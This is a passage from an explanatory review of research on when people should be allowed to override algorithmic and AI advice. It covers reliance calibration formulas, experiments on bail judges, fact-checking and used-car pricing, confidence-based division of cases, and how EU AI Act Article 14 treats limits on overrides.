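The worker is equally good at spotting mistakes in both columns, but overriding helps only when the algorithm is wrong often enough, which at these rates means more than about 29% of the time. Similarly, in the squared-error model of adjustments, a planner's noise does less damage relative to the benefit when the software's forecasts need large corrections. A fault like the one in Allegheny County temporarily moves an algorithm towards the right-hand column, where it makes more mistakes. If a company bans overrides because its algorithm is usually better, it will have nobody to correct the algorithm when something breaks.

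The county's threshold would also allow a more direct test of a limit on overrides. Calls that score 17 and 18 for removal from home should be much alike, but only those that score 18 need approval to close. A sudden drop in closures at 18 would measure the combined effect of the approval rule and the "mandatory" label. Researchers could then compare what happened to children just below and just above the threshold.

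### How much one person's overriding varies

None of these studies reports a standard deviation of reliance for each employee, but two of them contain evidence about it.

Hoffman and colleagues calculated an exception rate for each manager's group of applicants in each month. These monthly rates had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, while the managers' average rates had a standard deviation of about 10 points. The total variance is therefore about 225, of which about 100 is between managers. More than half of the variance comes from individual managers making exceptions more often at some times than at others.

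This rough calculation probably overstates how erratic the managers were, because their applicants changed from month to month. So did the number of green applicants who turned down offers, and the records would count those refusals as exceptions. Still, the calculation suggests that labelling managers "high-exception" or "low-exception" leaves out a large part of their behaviour. A monthly limit on the number of exceptions would restrict many ordinary managers in their unusual months, as well as those who overruled the test all year.

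Judges' reliance on algorithmic advice can change even when the rules for overriding it stay the same. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Shortly before an election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal soon after the election. Pretrial misconduct changed little, so following the algorithm more often doesn't seem to have made its use more effective.

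The likely reason is that releasing a high-risk defendant against advice is more dangerous for a judge just before an election. Judges had the same formal authority to override throughout, but the personal risk of using it rose and fell.

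## Whether limits make trust better calibrated or only make reliance higher

Bail judges facing an election followed an algorithm's recommendations more often, with no clear improvement in results. A limit on overriding could have the same effect. It nearly always raises average reliance, because it rules out some answers that depart from the advice, but it may not improve *calibration*. A person's reliance is well calibrated if they rely on the advice more in cases where it is accurate and less in cases where it is not, as appropriate reliance requires.

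Trust is well calibrated when someone's expectations of an algorithm match its performance. A limit on overriding the algorithm restricts people's answers but doesn't act on their expectations.

### A formula for yes-or-no advice

When the advice is a simple yes or no, three numbers determine how accurate the final decisions are:

accuracy = p × (rate of following correct advice) + (1 − p) × (rate of overriding wrong advice)

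Here p is the AI's own accuracy. Overriding wrong advice always produces the right answer, because there is only one other answer to give.

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and two people each follow its advice in 90% of cases. The first follows 90% of its correct advice and 90% of its wrong advice, and gets 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of decisions right. The second follows 95% of the correct advice but only 70% of the wrong advice, and gets 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 30% = 82% right. They rely on the AI equally often, but only the second does better than the AI would alone. A simple measure of calibration is the gap between the rates at which a person follows correct and wrong advice, which is zero for the first person and 25 percentage points for the second.

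The gap also reflects how good people are at the task. Someone who ignores the AI but is usually right will agree with correct advice more often than with wrong advice. RAIR and RSR avoid this problem by counting only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, but most workplaces don't record a first answer.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) separates how much advice people follow from how well they choose which advice to follow. How much they follow sets the range of accuracy they can reach, and how well they choose determines where in that range their accuracy falls. The table applies the paper's formulas to an AI that is right 70% of the time.

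| Share of advice followed | Lowest possible accuracy | Expected accuracy if people can't tell good advice from bad | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| 40% | 10% | 46% | 70% |
| 70% | 40% | 58% | 100% |
| 90% | 60% | 66% | 80% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

If an AI is right 70% of the time, someone who follows 70% of its advice could get every decision right by overriding only the wrong advice, or just 40% right by overriding only correct advice. However good their judgment is, people can't be more accurate than this AI unless they follow more than 40% of its advice. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, they would have to follow more than 80%.

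Suppose people choose between two options and the algorithm's advice is right 70% of the time. A limit that raises the share of advice they follow from 70% to 90% narrows the possible range of their accuracy from 40–100% to 60–80%. This protects a company from employees with terrible judgment about when to override the advice, but it also stops the company from gaining much from those with excellent judgment.

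Schoeffer and colleagues also score the quality of reliance from 0 to 1, where 0 is the lowest accuracy possible given how often people follow the AI and 1 is the highest. This score can mislead when researchers compare override rules. With the same AI, people who can't tell good advice from bad would score 0.5 on average if they follow half of it and 0.3 if they follow 70%. A rule could therefore lower the score without making anyone's judgment worse.

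### More following without better judgment

An experiment with used cars shows how accuracy can rise while calibration stays almost the same. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) varied what people saw, not what they were allowed to do, so the experiment doesn't test limits. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 listings with advice generated beforehand by OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time.

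One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical details, each with an explanation. The group with more information followed 77.4% of the correct advice, compared with 67.8% in the other group, but it also followed more of the wrong advice, 64.6% compared with 56.2%. The gap between following correct and wrong advice was nearly the same in both groups, at 12.8 percentage points with the extra information and 11.6 without it.

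The formula gives each group's accuracy in the experiment and what it would have been with a better or worse AI, if people had behaved the same way.

| AI's accuracy | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 53.4% | 52.2% |
| 75% (the experiment) | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| 80% | 63.0% | 69.0% |

With an AI that is right 80% of the time, accuracy rises by 6 points, from 63.0% to 69.0%, although people are hardly any better at telling good advice from bad. Their accuracy rises by 9.6 points when the advice is correct and falls by 8.4 points when it is wrong. Following the advice more often therefore raises overall accuracy only if 9.6p > 8.4(1 − p), where p is the proportion of advice that is correct, so p must exceed about 0.47.

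The loss on wrong advice is uncertain, because each group made only about 240 decisions where the advice was wrong. Mishra and colleagues detected no difference in how often their four groups overrode wrong advice. But when they pooled the groups, showing the separate verdicts lowered that rate from 41.9% to 35.8%, a statistically significant drop. If the true loss were zero, following more advice would help regardless of the AI's accuracy.

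All four groups did worse than the AI would have done alone. Participants overrode 30.5% of the advice, and about two thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

### What a uniform limit does to good and bad overrides

Suppose a company randomly blocked half of the overrides made by people like those who saw only the overall verdict. The table shows the result if they otherwise behaved as before.

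| Overrides blocked | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap | Accuracy if the AI is right 75% of the time | Accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points | 61.8% | 55.8% |
| Half | 83.9% | 78.1% | 5.8 points | 68.4% | 52.9% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0 | 75.0% | 50.0% |

Limiting overrides makes reliance less calibrated with both AIs. It makes decisions more accurate with the better AI but less accurate with the worse one. For these people, blocking overrides at random improves accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time.

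A limit on the number of overrides could do better than random blocking if people saved their overrides for when they had the best reasons. The limit would then remove more bad overrides than good ones, and calibration could improve. This requires people to know which of their overrides are good.

A cap on numerical adjustments limits changes made for good and bad reasons alike, so it can make reliance both steadier and less calibrated. Suppose two planners each handle ten products. For every product, the planner's own estimate is 100 units away from the algorithm's forecast. The algorithm is exactly right for five products, and the planner for the other five. One planner knows which forecasts are right and accepts only those. The other accepts five forecasts at random and rejects the rest. The company then caps adjustments at 20 units.

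| | Planner who knows, free | Planner who knows, capped | Planner who guesses, free | Planner who guesses, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average WOA | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Standard deviation of WOA | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Average WOA on good advice minus average WOA on bad advice | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average squared error | 0 | 3,200 | 5,000 | 4,200 |

(The last two rows for the planner who guesses are expected values.)

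The cap raises both planners' average reliance and cuts the variability of that reliance by about four fifths. The planner who knows loses most of their calibration, and their forecasts get much worse. The planner who guesses wasn't calibrated to begin with, and their forecasts get somewhat better because the cap shrinks their random rejections. A company that recorded only reliance couldn't tell these two results apart.

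### When people can't tell good advice from bad

Supporters of caps can argue that companies need them because calibration is poor. If staff override good and bad advice equally often, fewer overrides will mean fewer mistakes. Schoeffer and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no advice from an AI that is right more than half the time. In that case, expected accuracy rises linearly with the share of advice people follow. If the AI is right 80% of the time, people who follow 60% of its advice would be right 56% of the time, and those who follow 90% would be right 74% of the time.

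Sele and Chugunova's participants changed the worst recommendations no more often than the others, so they may have been unable to spot bad advice. But the same proof implies that such people can't be expected to beat the AI. If a company believes its staff can't spot bad advice, the most accurate rule is to make them accept all of it, and a cap on overrides is a compromise.

There can be good reasons to compromise. More people adopt a model when they can change its forecasts a little, so a must-accept rule may leave a company with fewer users. Algorithms also break, and the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County were less likely to follow scores when a fault had made them wrong. The proof also doesn't cover numerical forecasts, where a planner who can't tell which of two imprecise forecasts is better may still improve on both by averaging them.

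### Letting the AI's confidence decide who has authority

A company could instead vary people's authority from case to case. Agarwal and colleagues tested this idea with fact-checking (August 2026 version of their paper). Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could look things up online and earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

The AI was GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2024, without internet access. It estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true were true.

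In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and saw the AI's probability for every one. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%), but they and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, which is no better than a guess, people were right 62% of the time. When the AI was confident, people would have been right more often if they had copied it.

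From these results, the researchers worked out that the best rule was to let the AI decide alone when its probability was below 33% or above 69%. People would decide the remaining cases after seeing the AI's probability. About 2,000 new participants then tried this rule and four others.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without seeing the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, after seeing the AI's probability | 72.3% |
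| The AI (calculated) | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people who don't see its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |

The best rule did 2.6 points better than letting people decide every case with the AI's help, and 1.6 points better than the AI alone. Nearly all of this gain came from dividing the cases well. Showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

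People put in slightly less effort when they saw the AI's probability. They spent about 45 seconds on each statement, rather than 48, and looked things up less often. In the first stage, they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave a probability of 50%. This fits Athey and colleagues' prediction that people put in less effort as an AI gets better, but Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the drop in effort only slightly reduced the quality of what people found out. The divided rule leaves people with the uncertain cases, where they tried hardest. It also cut the human time spent per statement by more than half, counting statements the AI decided alone as taking no time.

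Agarwal and colleagues estimate that participants gave the AI's probabilities roughly the right weight but were too sure of their own research. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their slight neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1. A limit on overrides would therefore have helped mainly by restraining people's trust in themselves. An earlier study of professional radiologists found, by contrast, that they gave the AI too little weight but weren't overconfident. Employers therefore can't assume that their staff have the same problem as these amateurs.

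The best division of cases between people and AI also changes as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, did the same task with web search. It would be right 86.4% of the time on its own. The best rule would give people only 13.9% of the statements, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. If people had the final say on every statement, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These estimates assume that people would respond to a probability from GPT-5.6 Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o.

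Dividing cases this way makes the whole process better calibrated, because people can't override the AI where it is most reliable, but the people themselves are no better calibrated and would still override confident advice too often if they could. The rule also works badly when an AI is confident because it lacks an important fact. For example, forecasting software that has no data on a promotion may assign high confidence to a forecast of 600 units, and a planner who knows about the promotion couldn't correct it.

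### When the AI's confidence is wrong

If an AI overstates its confidence, the rule gives it cases that people should decide. Suppose an AI rates a group of statements 90% likely to be true, but only 57% are. It would call them all true and get 57% right, while people in the fact-checking experiment got about 64% right when the AI's stated probability was 57%.

Badly calibrated confidence also misleads people who are free to decide for themselves. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, had 184 people answer 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After giving a first answer, participants saw a suggestion labelled as high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the suggestions to look like an AI's, and half were right. In a pilot study, people working alone got only about 26% right.

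The confidence label was well calibrated in eight puzzles, with high confidence for a right suggestion or low confidence for a wrong one. The labels were reversed in seven puzzles and showed medium confidence in the other five. Accuracy rose by 20 points after people saw suggestions with well-calibrated labels, but by only 2 points with badly calibrated ones.

Bad labels led people both to accept wrong suggestions and to reject right ones. Fregosi and colleagues found that when a suggestion was wrong, the ratio of people giving up a right answer to keeping it was 0.14 with good labels and 0.46 with bad ones. When a suggestion was right, the ratio of people keeping a wrong answer to switching rose from 0.54 with good labels to 6.29 with bad ones, so people mostly rejected good advice when the AI was labeled as unsure.

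Participants rated suggestions with well-calibrated labels as slightly more useful (2.21 versus 2.09 on a four-point scale). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may have sensed when the confidence labels didn't fit. The accuracy results can be explained without this, because people who follow confident suggestions and ignore unconfident ones will do well with well-calibrated labels and badly with poorly calibrated ones. The two kinds of label also appeared on different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

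People can mistake other features of advice for signs of accuracy. In the used-car experiment, the AI gave one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the technical details, and it was right 75% of the time whether or not the two agreed. Yet when people could see that the verdicts agreed, they followed more of the correct advice (80.0%, up from 70.8%) and overrode less of the wrong advice (25.0%, down from 37.5%). Seeing the verdicts disagree made almost no difference.

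These results suggest that it is risky to let people override an AI only when it reports low confidence. In the eight logic puzzles with good labels, every confident suggestion was right, so this rule would have blocked only mistaken overrides. In the seven with bad labels, it would have forced people to accept every confident wrong answer. An employer would need to check the AI's confidence against real outcomes before adopting such a rule, and keep checking as conditions changed.

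### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require that people can override *high-risk* AI systems. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as National Law Review explains. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to stop the system and to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

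The duty falls mainly on providers, the companies that supply the systems. The guide *EU AI Act Human Oversight* stresses that a written procedure promising a human check isn't enough, because the system has to make that check possible. Article 26(2), as summarised in Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, also requires employers and other organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

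As of December 2026, Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. Under the amended *Article 113*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery.

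Article 14 requires these abilities only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate, so it is hard to predict how regulators and courts will treat particular limits. A must-accept rule is the most likely to conflict with Article 14, because nobody could reject a bad output. Letting an AI decide alone in cases where its confidence is high raises the same problem unless someone can reverse those decisions.

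A limit on the number of overrides could conflict with the words "in any particular situation" once a person has used them all. A cap on the size of each change lets people adjust every output but not reject one. Suppose a hiring tool gives an applicant 30 points out of 100 and the cap is 5 points. A recruiter who discovers that the tool has confused two applicants could raise the score only to 35.

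An adjustment floor seems easier to defend, since it allows large corrections and blocks only small ones. Requiring a reason also lets people override the advice, unless the paperwork is so burdensome that they can't do so in practice. Requiring a supervisor's approval is harder to judge, because the judgment may depend on whether the employer has assigned oversight to the worker or to the supervisor.

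Ordinary sales forecasts are unlikely to count as high-risk, so a manufacturer could probably still cap its planners' adjustments. Hoffman and colleagues suggest limiting how often hiring managers can overrule a job test, but an EU employer that wanted to do this would have to consider Article 14, even if most of the managers' overrides were mistakes.
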